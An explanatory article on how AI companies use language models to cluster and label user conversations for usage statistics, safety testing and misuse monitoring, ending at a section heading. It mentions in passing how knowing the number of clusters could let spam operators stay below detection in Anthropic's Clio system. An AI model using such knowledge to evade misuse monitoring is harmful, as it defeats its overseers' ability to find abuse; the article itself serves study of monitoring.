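# Model-generated taxonomies of user requests in AI safety training and monitoring

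## What a request taxonomy is and where it is used

A request taxonomy is a set of named categories, often arranged in levels, that companies and researchers use to sort the requests people send to an AI model. A category can be as broad as "writing" or as narrow as "letters disputing a rental deposit". AI companies now have language models do most of the sorting, on samples of a hundred thousand to several million conversations. They publish some of the results as statistics on how people use AI, and their staff use others to decide what to train a model on, what to test it for and which kinds of misuse to investigate.

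### One conversation, step by step

In an invented example, a tenant pastes into a chatbot a letter from her landlord, who plans to keep her £900 deposit because of a stained carpet. The tenant explains that the stain was there when she moved in, gives her name and address, and asks for a reply that will get her money back. The chatbot drafts the reply.

Some weeks later, the company draws a sample of conversations that includes the tenant's. A labelling model is a language model that summarises conversations, names categories or assigns conversations to them. Here it identifies the task the user wants done in each conversation. A question like this, answered for every conversation, is called a facet. The tenant's answer might be "write a letter disputing a landlord's deduction from a deposit", with her name and address left out. Software then converts that phrase into an embedding, a list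 of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Hers is close to several hundred others about deposits, overdue repairs and rent increases, and the corresponding conversations form a cluster. The labelling model uses some of these conversations to name the cluster "draft letters in disputes with landlords" and places it under a wider category, "legal and housing help".

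An analyst sees the cluster's name and size, but not the tenant's letter. If only two or three people had made such a request, the analyst would not see the cluster, because it would fall below the aggregation threshold, the minimum number of accounts and conversations a cluster needs to be shown.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes roughly these steps for a system built at Anthropic. Staff who train the model may then find that its letters to landlords often cite the wrong country's law, and commission new training examples on tenancy. Staff who test it may add deposit disputes to their question set. Staff who watch for misuse may notice that four hundred accounts have sent nearly the same letter with different tenants' names, which would suggest fraud, though each letter looks innocent by itself.

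The company may also run a safety classifier, a model that flags or blocks individual messages or conversations that may break the rules. Letters full of names and addresses could trigger it. To check for this, staff can have the labelling model give each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5 for how worrying it is, then look for clusters with many flags but low scores. Tamkin and colleagues found such a cluster of conversations in which people wanted help with their own résumés.

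### Fixed lists and discovered categories

The tenant's category came from the conversations themselves, so it belongs to a bottom-up taxonomy. In a top-down taxonomy, people choose the categories before sorting the conversations, for example by taking them from a usage policy or a law.

A company's usage policy can serve as a request taxonomy, with each prohibition as a category. Anthropic's policy prohibits political campaigning and sexually explicit content, among other things. Other taxonomies come from outside the companies. To develop one, a working group at MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, interviewed 12 civil society experts and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and more than 50 safety datasets over ten weeks, according to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024). Version 1.0 of the benchmark, described in *AILuminate* (2025),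 has 12 hazard categories in three classes: physical hazards, nonphysical ones such as psychological or economic damage, and contextual ones, where the risk depends on the situation.

AIR 2024 is much more detailed, with 314 specific risks grouped into 45, then 16, then 4 broader categories. Its compilers identified the risks by hand from 8 government regulations from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the list into test prompts and compared three earlier safety benchmarks with it. The most thorough covered 32 of the 45 categories. None of the three covered automated decision-making, such as having a model decide a loan application, although regulators in all three jurisdictions name it as a risk.

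Clustering would not have exposed that gap if users seldom asked for loan decisions, because every cluster has members. A fixed list can include a category that turns out to be empty, which is informative. Clustering would not expose rare, very dangerous requests either. Tamkin and colleagues state that their system picks up only patterns across many conversations, so it is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

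The bottom-up method can reveal uses that a fixed list misses because its compilers did not think of them. Tamkin and colleagues report that it found a large cluster of conversations in which many different accounts asked Anthropic's model Claude for search-engine keywords on one topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so checking each message against a list of banned content would have flagged nothing. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated and removed them.

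The best direct comparison ran both methods on the same data. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who were paid to share their ChatGPT histories. They first sorted the conversations into 24 fixed topics that OpenAI had created for its own research. The results were similar to OpenAI's worldwide figures, with practical guidance at 28.8% and seeking information at 22.0%. They then clustered each country's conversations separately and found differences between countries. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest cluster in Pakistan, at 7.2%, while current affairs was the second largest in Nigeria. Ways of earning money online ranked in the top five in India and Pakistan, and religious questions were prominent only in Nigeria and Pakistan.

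Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say the fixed topics absorb these uses into generic categories. That is somewhat overstated for translation and health, since OpenAI's 24 topics include one for each, and the fixed scheme also ranked Pakistan first for translation. Religion and online earning are better evidence for their claim. The clusters are also harder to compare across countries. Each country has its own set of 36 to 53 clusters, so the researchers had to merge the sets into ten broad themes by matching keywords in the labels.

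*Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025) argues more generally that categories a model derives from one set of conversations describe that set, so researchers have to rebuild them for each platform and then struggle to compare the results. This objection is stronger against clusters that analysts regenerate with every sample than against a bottom-up taxonomy that they freeze and reuse, although a frozen taxonomy, like a policy list, misses new uses.

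### Why models do the sorting

The most obvious reason to use a model is volume. People sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Even a sample of 100,000 conversations would take one person about ten months of full-time work to read, at one minute each. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of an automated run over that number at $48.81.

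Privacy is also a concern, because users tell chatbots about their illnesses, employers and marriages and would not expect a stranger at the company to read what they wrote. Microsoft's analysts work in what they call an "eyes-off" environment, which releases only aggregate figures. Tamkin and colleagues also worry about the reviewers, since the work is repetitive and some of the material is distressing. They wanted a method that could find risks nobody had thought to list, so giving reviewers a checklist would not be enough.

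The privacy argument is weaker for safety work. When Anthropic's safety staff use the system, they drop the aggregation threshold and can trace results back to accounts. Models sort the conversations first, but a small authorised group may read the flagged ones.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) concedes that a badly worded facet question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Privacy arguments for keeping people from reading the text tend to leave out this drawback.

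### A short history

Researchers outside the companies first got a large view of chatbot use from two public collections. One of them, LMSYS-Chat-1M, was released in 2023 and holds one million conversations with 25 models, collected from April to August of that year on the demonstration site of a chatbot called Vicuna and on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) points out that users knew they were talking to a language model, and many had come to see what it could do. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) therefore treats the conversations as evaluation sessions. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* also clusters the opening prompts into 20 topics, an early and rough bottom-up taxonomy. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) reports overlaps between topics and near-duplicates that had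 to be merged by hand for that study.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected one million conversations for *WildChat* by offering free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to share their transcripts. A much larger release came later. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in its daily conversations towards the end of the period, and used only the data from before September 2024 to exclude activity that did not look like conversation.

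WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are not representative samples of what people ask chatbots, so the categories drawn from them differ. *WildVis* (2024) found a distinct cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and one about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Tamkin and colleagues ran their own system on both and found that coding was common in each, but LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations that tested a model's abilities and limits. Researchers still rely on the two collections because anyone can open a conversation and check whether its label fits, which isn't possible with company data.

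Microsoft's TnT-LLM, which Wan, Safavi and colleagues presented in 2024, uses a language model to write the taxonomy. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) describes it as having two parts, one that generates the categories and one that classifies texts into them. In December 2024, Anthropic announced Clio, the system behind the search-keyword case, along with an analysis of one million Claude conversations in which web and mobile app development made up over 10%. The tool is now called Anthropic Insights, according to a note dated 24 August 2026 on the announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024).

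OpenAI took the top-down approach in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, in which a language model sorted messages into 24 fixed topics. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the study covered 1.5 million conversations, and the researchers read none of the messages. So a top-down taxonomy, in which people choose the categories and a model applies them, can be just as automated as a bottom-up one.

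### Who uses these systems now

By late 2026 all three companies were publishing results from such systems. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (November 2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. In a pilot that spring, Anthropic also ran studies for groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, each on roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups tested their facet questions on WildChat, where they could read the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, which Anthropic attributes to WildChat's lean towards casual and creative use.

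OpenAI regularly publishes figures under the name OpenAI Signals. *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (OpenAI, 2026) introduces the October 2026 release, which sorts work-related use into 165 activities across nearly 100 countries. The activities belong to a standard classification of work, so economists can compare them with labour statistics.

Microsoft combined the two approaches to classify requests to its office assistant, M365 Copilot. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran TnT-LLM on WildChat and merged the resulting categories with a list from product managers. The learned categories therefore came from the requests of people using a free ChatGPT site, and the product managers' list was meant to make the taxonomy fit office work. About 8% of prompts were classified as ambiguous or "other".

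Universities also classify user requests. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a language model sorted 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a panel of American volunteers into 28 subjects. Health was the largest, at one conversation in ten. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that OpenAI's figures for the same product put practical advice first, at 28.1% of requests. The samples differ, but so do the categories. OpenAI's "practical advice" includes health questions along with tutoring and how-to requests, so which use of ChatGPT ranks first depends a good deal on who defined the categories.

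### Describing use and deciding things

Most of the published work uses these taxonomies to estimate prevalence, the true share of conversations that belong to a category. But companies also act on the categories. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the page of the team that studies Claude's effects on people, says that findings inform changes to Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements. In one such use, 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of Claude Mythos Preview's task preferences drew on clusters of real use, according to the *Clio* entry in an outside index of the model's system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model.

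A labelling error does more harm when someone bases a decision on it. Suppose the labelling model files the tenant's cluster under "writing" instead of "legal and housing help". In a chart of how people use the product, this adds a fraction of a percentage point to writing and misleads hardly anyone. If the company uses that chart to decide how many legal questions go into its next test, tenancy law may get none, and a model that misquotes it will pass. If safety staff search the mislabelled category for offenders, someone may lose an account over a harmless request, such as a letter about a carpet. Tamkin and colleagues called their system's outputs preliminary, asked for further validation before anyone based a decision on them, and said that Anthropic took no automatic action against accounts based on clusters alone.

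## Building the taxonomy from conversations

Tamkin and colleagues published Clio's procedure, including the prompts and most of the settings. The choices at each step affect the final categories, and other research groups have chosen differently.

### Drawing the sample

To chart general use, Anthropic sampled one million conversations at random, so short and long conversations were equally likely to be chosen. To compare use across languages, it sampled Claude's individual replies instead and kept only the latest sampled reply from each conversation. The labelling model then read the conversation up to that reply.

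Sampling individual replies favours long conversations, because each reply gives its conversation another chance of being selected. Suppose 900 of 1,000 conversations have a single reply, and the other 100 are coding sessions with 20 replies each. If a program picks each reply with a probability of 1%, it will pick 9 of the short conversations on average. It misses a coding session only if it passes over all 20 replies, which has a probability of 0.99^20, or about 82%. So about 18 coding sessions enter the sample, and coding makes up two thirds of the sample although it is only 10% of the conversations. In general, a conversation with *m* replies enters the sample with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*, where *p* is the chance of picking any one reply. When *p* is very small, this is close to *m* × *p*, so a conversation twice as long is about twice as likely to be included.

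A researcher who wants to know how often people ask a chatbot for legal help should sample conversations, while a team that wants to know what most of the model's work is spent on has reason to sample replies. Percentages from the two kinds of sample are not comparable.

A taxonomy also depends on which conversations are left out. Anthropic's published figures cover the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai but not business customers. For M365 Copilot, Counts and colleagues excluded European data that Microsoft keeps separate under its EU Data Boundary. They also excluded schools and universities, so their taxonomy cannot show how students use the product.

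An analyst can also limit the sample to one topic. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic asked Claude whether each conversation related, even loosely, to American politics or voting, and clustered only those that got a yes. Election requests might fill only one or two clusters in a general sample, but clustering them on their own can separate campaign material from questions about how to register to vote.

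Researchers also have to decide what counts as one conversation, because many people keep a single chat open for weeks and use it for everything. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) divided the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 Americans into smaller units. They kept sessions of ten prompts or fewer whole. In longer sessions, they started a new unit when a sufficiently long prompt shared no uncommon word with the prompt before it. This produced about 395,000 units from 1.1 million prompts. The rule takes little computation, but it will split a discussion when the user changes vocabulary without changing the subject.

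Agnes AI, a chatbot platform in Singapore, gave each user one continuous thread. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore split these threads into sessions at every gap of at least 30 minutes. They classified each session's opening message and every later exchange, because users often start with one purpose and move on to another.

Microsoft picked one prompt at random from each conversation and showed the labelling model three others as context. Without context, a prompt such as "give me 10 more" could fit any category. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used the beginning of each conversation, reasoning that users typically establish their task early. They took five exchanges for the fixed topics and ten for the discovered ones. If the tenant had spent twelve exchanges on what counts as fair wear and tear before asking for her letter,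 both limits would have excluded that request.

### Summarising each conversation

A program can compute some facets directly, such as the number of turns. For others, the labelling model reads the conversation and answers a question. The main question in Clio is what the user's overall request is. Anthropic supplies the opening words of the answer, "The user's overall request for the assistant is to", and the model completes it in at most two sentences, without proper nouns. The answer is in English whatever language the user wrote in, so a Japanese letter to a landlord and a Spanish one can end up in the same cluster.

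The question determines which conversations are clustered together. If it were about the user's prompting style, the tenant's letter might join a cluster of polite, detailed requests about cooking and tax. Clio usually extracts several facets and clusters on one of them. Analysts can then look up the other facets for each cluster, such as the share of conversations in Spanish or the average concern score.

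Any detail the summary omits is lost to the clustering. Tamkin and colleagues illustrate their system with conversations from WildChat, including one in which the user pastes in a quiz question about what was "NOT an issue that the Colonists had with England (1 Point)". The "1 Point" suggests a graded test. The summary describes the user as wanting answers to multiple-choice questions on the history of the colonies and doesn't mention grading. The conversation then goes into a cluster named "Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics", which would hold students taking a test as well as teachers writing one. An analyst couldn't estimate cheating from that cluster and would have to go back to the conversations with another question.

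Roy Chowdhury and Garimella embedded the text of the conversations directly instead of summarizing it first, which saves one model call per conversation. However, their embeddings reflect everything in the text, including the chatbot's replies, whereas Clio's reflect only the answer to one question.

### From summaries to clusters

Clio turns each summary into an embedding of 768 numbers, using a freely available model called all-mpnet-base-v2. It then groups the embeddings with k-means, an old and simple clustering method. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, *k*, and the method looks for the division that minimises

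$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{i\in C_j}\lVert x_i-\mu_j\rVert^2,\qquad \mu_j=\frac{1}{|C_j|}\sum_{i\in C_j}x_i .$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the embedding of summary *i*, *C*ⱼ is cluster *j*, and *μ*ⱼ is that cluster's centroid, the average of its embeddings. The goal of k-means is to minimize the sum of the squared distances between each embedding and the centroid of its cluster.

The usual procedure starts with *k* provisional centroids and assigns each summary to the nearest one. It then moves each centroid to the average of its assigned summaries, reassigns the summaries, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The total squared distance between summaries and their centroids never rises between rounds, but the procedure can still stop at a division that is not the best one, so different starting centroids may produce different clusters.

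Suppose there were four embeddings, the single numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10. With one cluster, the centroid is 5.5 and the total squared distance is 65. With two clusters, the centroids settle at 1.5 and 9.5 and the total is 1. With four clusters, every number is its own centroid and the total is zero. Adding clusters can keep reducing the total until it reaches zero, so the formula cannot by itself determine how many there should be.

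K-means divides any set of points into clusters, whether or not there are gaps between them. Tamkin and colleagues think requests to chatbots mostly do not fall into natural kinds. They describe conversation types as a continuum and report that k-means worked surprisingly well for finding neighbourhoods within it. For example, a letter to a letting agent about insurance falls between a letter to a landlord and a letter to an insurer. A method that relies on gaps to separate clusters may not find any in such data. If requests did fall into natural kinds, k-means' disregard for gaps would be a weakness.

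HDBSCAN looks for dense regions separated by sparser ones and leaves the points in the sparse regions unassigned. Grootendorst (2022) built BERTopic, a widely used topic-finding tool, around it. Distances lose much of their meaning in hundreds of dimensions, so BERTopic first compresses the embeddings with UMAP. Leaving out the unassigned points should give cleaner topics, which Grootendorst counts as an advantage.

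HDBSCAN can leave some requests out of every cluster, which can be a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know how common each kind of request is. *RAILS* (Oliya, Sawczuk and Białobrzeski, 2026) reports that Zendesk, which sells customer support software, ran UMAP and HDBSCAN on about 110,000 support tickets from each of four client businesses. For three of the four, the method left between 34% and 40% of the tickets without a topic. Other settings would have changed those figures, but k-means assigns every ticket to a cluster whatever the settings.

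A drawback of k-means is that its boundaries are partly arbitrary. The tenant's letter might lie almost as close to a cluster of formal complaints as to the one about landlords, but k-means assigns it to only one of them. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that several clusters can describe the same behaviour. An analyst who finds a cluster of deposit disputes at 0.1% of conversations cannot conclude that deposit disputes make up 0.1% of use, because a neighbouring cluster may contain just as many.

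### How many clusters

Anthropic adjusts the number of clusters, *k*, to the size of the sample and sometimes uses many thousands. It does not publish the values. Someone who knew them could work out how many spam accounts to run without the accounts forming their own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues' cost estimate assumes 100 conversations per cluster, or 1,000 clusters for 100,000 conversations.

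Roy Chowdhury and Garimella made 500 small clusters for each country and then repeatedly merged the most similar ones. They looked at a tree diagram of each country's merges and stopped at a natural-looking break, aiming for about 50 topics. This gave 50 topics for India, 45 for Nigeria, 36 for Brazil and 53 for Pakistan. Starting with many small clusters means that a narrow subject can form its own cluster before it is merged into a broader one. But because every country started with 500 clusters, those from smaller samples were finer, averaging 59 conversations in Pakistan and 178 in India. The final number of topics also depends on the researchers' judgement, so Pakistan's longer list is not evidence that Pakistanis use ChatGPT for more things than Brazilians do.

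### Naming a cluster

At this stage a cluster is only a list of summaries. To name it, Clio gives a more capable model 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that are closest to its centroid. The model writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, which must fit the summaries in the cluster and distinguish them from those nearby.

Neighbouring summaries help the model choose a more specific name for the tenant's cluster. A model given only the cluster's members could reasonably choose "Write formal letters". If the neighbouring summaries concern letters to insurers and employers, that name fits them too, so the model has to identify the landlord as the feature that distinguishes this cluster.

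BERTopic originally did something similar by counting words. Grootendorst objected to an earlier practice of describing a topic by the words nearest its centroid, since a cluster is often not a neat ball around its centre and such words can mislead. In BERTopic, a word *t* in cluster *c* gets the score

$$W_{t,c}=tf_{t,c}\cdot\log\left(1+\frac{A}{tf_t}\right),$$

where *tf*ₜ,꜀ is how often the word occurs in the cluster, *tf*ₜ is how often it occurs in all clusters together, and *A* is the average number of words per cluster. Say that *A* is 10,000. If "deposit" occurs 200 times in the tenant's cluster and 250 times overall, it scores about 743. If "letter" occurs 300 times in the cluster but 20,000 times overall, it scores about 122. The more frequent word loses because it is frequent everywhere.

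Readers must still guess the topic from a list of high-scoring words, so many BERTopic users now have a language model name it. The BERTopic documentation lists text generation as a supported option. The tool's parts are interchangeable, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella replaced HDBSCAN with k-means in a pipeline they still call BERTopic. They gave GPT-4o mini the most typical conversations and distinctive words from each cluster and had it draft a label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked the drafts, so that no model checked its own labels, and the researchers reviewed the result.

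The checking model could also flag a cluster as having no common subject. The software then moved each conversation in that cluster to the topic it most resembled, or left it out if no topic was close enough. The final topics cover between 91% and 95% of each country's conversations. Clio's published procedure has no equivalent step, and a model that has to name every cluster will also name those with no common subject.

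### Arranging the clusters in levels

A thousand cluster names are too many to take in at once, so Clio groups the clusters into broader categories. Their names and descriptions may not all fit into a single prompt, so the system first sorts the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, again using embeddings and k-means. The model proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood. It is also given the nearest clusters outside the neighbourhood, so that a theme on the border is counted only once. The model then merges duplicate proposals and assigns each cluster to one of the remaining categories, which are listed in random order because models tend to favour certain positions in a list. Finally, it renames each category to fit the clusters assigned to it.

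The process repeats until the top level is short enough to read. The number of categories shrinks by the same factor each time, so reducing 1,000 clusters to a target of 10 top-level categories creates a middle level of about 100. Tamkin and colleagues also tried purely mathematical ways of building the levels, including HDBSCAN, but found the results worse.

Their WildChat examples show how the levels turn out:

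| The user's request | Cluster | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday concepts that are real in one philosophical sense but not in another | Discuss deep philosophical and existential questions about reality and life | Explain and discuss philosophical concepts and existential questions | Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields |
| How to use less of a graphics processor when training a language model | Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation | Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models | Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields |
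| A caption for a video on marketing for small businesses | Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics | Create and optimize diverse social media content across platforms | Develop digital marketing strategies and content for diverse business needs |
| Why a team in an online game would want to play when the best teams are online | Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings | Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies | Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment |

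The clusters in the left half of the table are informative, but the top-level categories are less so. At the top level, a question about metaphysics and a question about graphics processors share a category that could hold almost anything, and a request for help winning a game falls under creating and analysing media. This happens partly because the instructions require the model to assign every cluster to the best available category, even if none fits. The model also assigns whole clusters at a time, so one poor decision can move a hundred conversations. A published chart of top-level categories therefore shows the least reliable part of the taxonomy, and staff looking for gaps in training or testing should work from the clusters.

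In its prompts for proposing and merging categories at each level, Anthropic also tells the model that names which clearly describe harmful behaviour are slightly preferable. That makes sense for a safety team, which would rather see "fraudulent letters to landlords" than have those requests grouped under "correspondence". In a study of ordinary use, the same instruction could make harmful requests look more prominent than they are.

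### What a run costs

Tamkin and colleagues estimate the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices. They assume that each conversation is 1,000 tokens long, with 300 tokens of instructions and a 100-token summary. Tokens are the word fragments by which companies charge for model use, and all prices in the table are per million tokens.

| Step | Text read by the model | Text written by the model | Cost |
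|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Claude 3 Haiku) | 130 million tokens at $0.25 = $32.50 | 10 million at $1.25 = $12.50 | $45.00 |
| Cluster names (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 1 million at $3 = $3.00 | 50,000 at $15 = $0.75 | $3.75 |
| Levels (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 18,000 at $3 = $0.05 | 600 at $15 = $0.01 | $0.06 |
| Total | | | $48.81 |

The token counts in the table's lower rows look too low. Naming a cluster takes 100 summaries of about 100 tokens each, or 10,000 tokens. Naming 1,000 clusters therefore takes 10 million tokens, ten times the number in the table, which raises the input cost from $3 to $30. Assigning 1,000 clusters to broader categories, one at a time, must also take far more than the 18,000 tokens listed. With both corrections, a run would still cost less than $100, or about a tenth of a cent per conversation.

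Summaries still account for most of the cost, so Anthropic used its cheapest model for them and a better one for the names. But only the cheap model reads the conversations, so if it summarizes the tenant's request incorrectly, the better model can't detect the error.

### Writing the categories first

Clio sorts conversations into groups and then works out what the groups are. Microsoft's *TnT-LLM* (Wan, Safavi and colleagues, 2024) instead has a language model name and define the categories before sorting conversations into them.

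The model first summarises a modest sample of conversations in about 20 words each, and the software divides the summaries into batches. The model drafts a taxonomy from the first batch. For each later batch, it checks how well the current draft fits, lists the problems and revises the draft. If the first batch held no housing questions, the draft might have a category for legal advice but none for renting, and a later batch with many questions about deposits and evictions could lead the model to add one. After a set number of revisions, the software prompts the model to check the taxonomy's format and quality. Wan and colleagues compare the repeated revisions to stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, in which software adjusts a model a little after every batch of data.

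When a model drafts the taxonomy, the analyst can specify at the start its purpose, the number of categories and the maximum length of their names. With k-means, the only comparable control is the number of clusters. But a use that is missing from the sample will have no category, and a draft of a few dozen categories has less room for unusual uses than a thousand clusters.

Next, the language model labels a larger sample using the finished list. Those labels train a small conventional classifier, such as a logistic regression, which then labels everything else. The classifier takes very little compute to run and can label conversations as they happen, but it also learns the language model's mistakes. Wan and colleagues report that such a classifier did about as well as the language model, and sometimes better, on conversations from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot.

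A conversation that fits no category goes into "Other", so the size of "Other" measures how much the taxonomy misses. K-means provides no such measure because it assigns every conversation to a cluster. In 2026, *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* still used TnT-LLM, a method from 2024, as one of two state-of-the-art baselines. The other, CLIMB, sorts job advertisements. Like Clio, it clusters embeddings before a model names the groups.

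### The taxonomy for M365 Copilot

Counts and colleagues merged WildChat categories and the product managers' list into a two-level taxonomy that includes "Meeting Management". That category almost certainly came from the managers, since the WildChat site had no access to users' calendars.

The team then wrote the categories into a prompt for GPT-4.1 mini. They added examples of correct and incorrect classifications, also from WildChat, until the model's results on test conversations stopped improving. The model classifies each Copilot prompt twice, first into a broad category and then into a narrower one within it. The second pass therefore cannot correct a mistake made in the first. For example, if a request to tidy up a spreadsheet formula goes into "Content Refinement", the model can no longer assign it to a programming category.

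To compare Copilot with ChatGPT, the team matched its narrower categories by hand to OpenAI's topics. It put image analysis under "Multimedia" and Excel data analysis under "Technical Help". This is a sensible way to compare two taxonomies, but each match required judgement. If the team had put Excel work under a data analysis heading, Copilot's lead over ChatGPT in technical help, 14% to 10%, would have shrunk.

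### Fixed schemes

Applying an existing scheme is the simplest design. The analyst puts the category definitions into a prompt and has a model choose among them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did this with OpenAI's 24 topics, using GPT-5 mini and OpenAI's published prompt. To keep the cost down, they labelled each conversation once, whereas OpenAI had labelled individual messages.

A long list of categories needs to be narrowed before a model picks from it. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's classification of work, has 332 activities at the level of detail Microsoft uses. To classify 105,000 Copilot conversations, Counts and colleagues used embeddings to narrow these to the 20 most likely candidates, then had GPT-4.1 mini pick from those.

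The model may assign more than one activity to a conversation. If it finds four, it adds a quarter to the count of each, so that every conversation has equal weight. K-means and the Copilot categories allow only one label, which makes totals simpler but doesn't fully describe requests like the tenant's, which involve both writing and law. Counts and colleagues also dropped any activity below 0.05% of the total, or roughly 50 conversations, as a possible false detection, which left 169 of the 332 activities. That is a reasonable precaution in a study of the labour market, but a search for rare misuse would lose the cases the analyst was looking for.

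### A list that grows

K-means builds its clusters from scratch on every run, so an analyst who runs it again next month gets new clusters with new names, and someone has to match them to the old ones. Zendesk had this problem with its weekly reports on support tickets, and Oliya and colleagues designed RAILS to solve it.

RAILS keeps a permanent list of labels. For each new ticket, it uses embeddings to find the five most similar labels on the list. A language model receives 15 tickets at a time, together with the labels found for them, and for each ticket it either reuses a label, writes a new one or marks the ticket as noise, such as an empty or automatic message. If a new label has a similarity above 0.85 to an existing one, on a scale where 1 is identical, the software merges it into the old one. The first batches run one after another, because several copies of the model working from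 an empty list would each create their own label for the same topic.

Embeddings matter less here than in Clio, because they only suggest labels and the language model makes the final choice. When Oliya and colleagues tried three embedding models, the results hardly changed, but changing the language model made a large difference. On tickets from the four client businesses, the model reused an existing label about 90% of the time, and the list levelled off at between 534 and 1,259 labels. A run took 20 minutes, compared with four minutes for HDBSCAN.

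On six public test sets, RAILS with Claude Sonnet 4.5 put an average of 59.3% of texts into the right category, against 51.2% for the best earlier method that uses a language model, 36.2% for k-means and 32.3% for BERTopic. The comparison somewhat favors RAILS because its designers wrote a separate prompt for each test set, with examples of how specific the labels should be, while k-means and BERTopic had no such guidance. With Amazon's Nova Lite, the cheap model that Zendesk uses, RAILS scored 48.8%, below the earlier method. Nova Lite costs $1.08 per 100,000 tickets, and Sonnet would cost $59.16. These prices are not comparable with Clio's, since the average ticket is only 55 tokens long.

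Support tickets also differ from chatbot conversations. A ticket usually has one subject and concerns one company's products. A general chatbot would need a far longer list of labels, and it is unclear whether that list would level off in the same way. RAILS also adds labels but never splits, renames or retires them. If "letters to landlords" came to include thousands of fraudulent letters, they would stay under that label until somebody intervened.

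### Choosing a design

Clustering from scratch is the best choice for exploration. It needs no predefined list of categories and can handle a thousand small groups. It is also cheap enough to run several times with different questions. The boundaries between clusters are arbitrary and their names imperfect, but this does little harm if the analyst treats a cluster as a reason to look further.

Tracking how common a type of request is over time requires fixed categories. If deposit disputes rise from 0.1% to 0.2% of conversations between two separate runs of k-means, the rental market may have changed or a cluster boundary may have moved. A written list of categories with definitions, applied by prompt or by a trained classifier, removes this ambiguity, although changing the model that applies the list can reintroduce it. The list can come from a policy, TnT-LLM, or clusters that the analyst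 has named, cleaned up and frozen. It should include an "Other" category, and the analyst should cluster again when that category grows. RAILS is a compromise for teams that need stable labels but cannot wait for a revision.

Enforcement needs both approaches, at different stages. Clustering can reveal that many accounts are sending nearly the same request, as it did with the search keywords. A safety team will want small clusters for this, so that a modest operation is not hidden in a large harmless group. But a cluster's name comes from a sample of 50 summaries and may not fit every member. The tenant's honest letter could be placed in a cluster called "Send fraudulent letters to landlords" because it resembled the others. To decide what happens to her account, the company has to compare her own conversation with the written rule, and at Anthropic an authorised member of staff reads the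 conversation first.

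## Keeping private information out of the categories

The tenant's conversation contains her name, her address and the text of her landlord's letter. A labelling model has to read all of it to write a summary, and anything it copies into that summary could reach the analysts who read the cluster names, or the public if the company releases them.

Tamkin and colleagues treat information as private if it could identify a person, a small group (such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15) or a specific organisation. Clio processes conversations in a restricted computing environment and releases only the clusters, after applying four layers of protection.

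### Clio's four layers

Privacy protection starts with the summaries, from which the labelling model is instructed to omit names, locations, phone numbers, email addresses "and so on", along with all proper nouns. The summary of the tenant's request should therefore mention a landlord and a deposit without identifying whose they are.

Next, the software discards any cluster below the aggregation threshold. The threshold counts accounts as well as conversations, because otherwise a cluster of one person's 200 conversations about the same lawsuit would pass.

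The model that names and describes the remaining clusters gets its own instruction to leave out private information. Finally, another model, the auditor, reads each name and description and rates it on this scale:

| Score | Who could be identified | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person or a very small group | A request for help with the user's own résumé |
| 2 | A specific organisation or community | A jingle for a start-up, with the start-up's name |
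| 3 | Someone among several thousand people | An email inviting relatives to Springfield, Ohio |
| 4 | Someone, but only with a lot of further information | Recipes for the regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
| 5 | Nobody | The difference between lists and sets in Python |

The software removes clusters that score 1 or 2. When Anthropic looks for misuse, it drops the auditor along with the threshold.

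Tamkin and colleagues considered formal guarantees, which put a mathematical limit on what an output can reveal, but found them hard to apply to a system that writes free text. Instead, they relied on several imperfect layers of protection and tested whether the layers worked together.

### The test on 5,000 conversations

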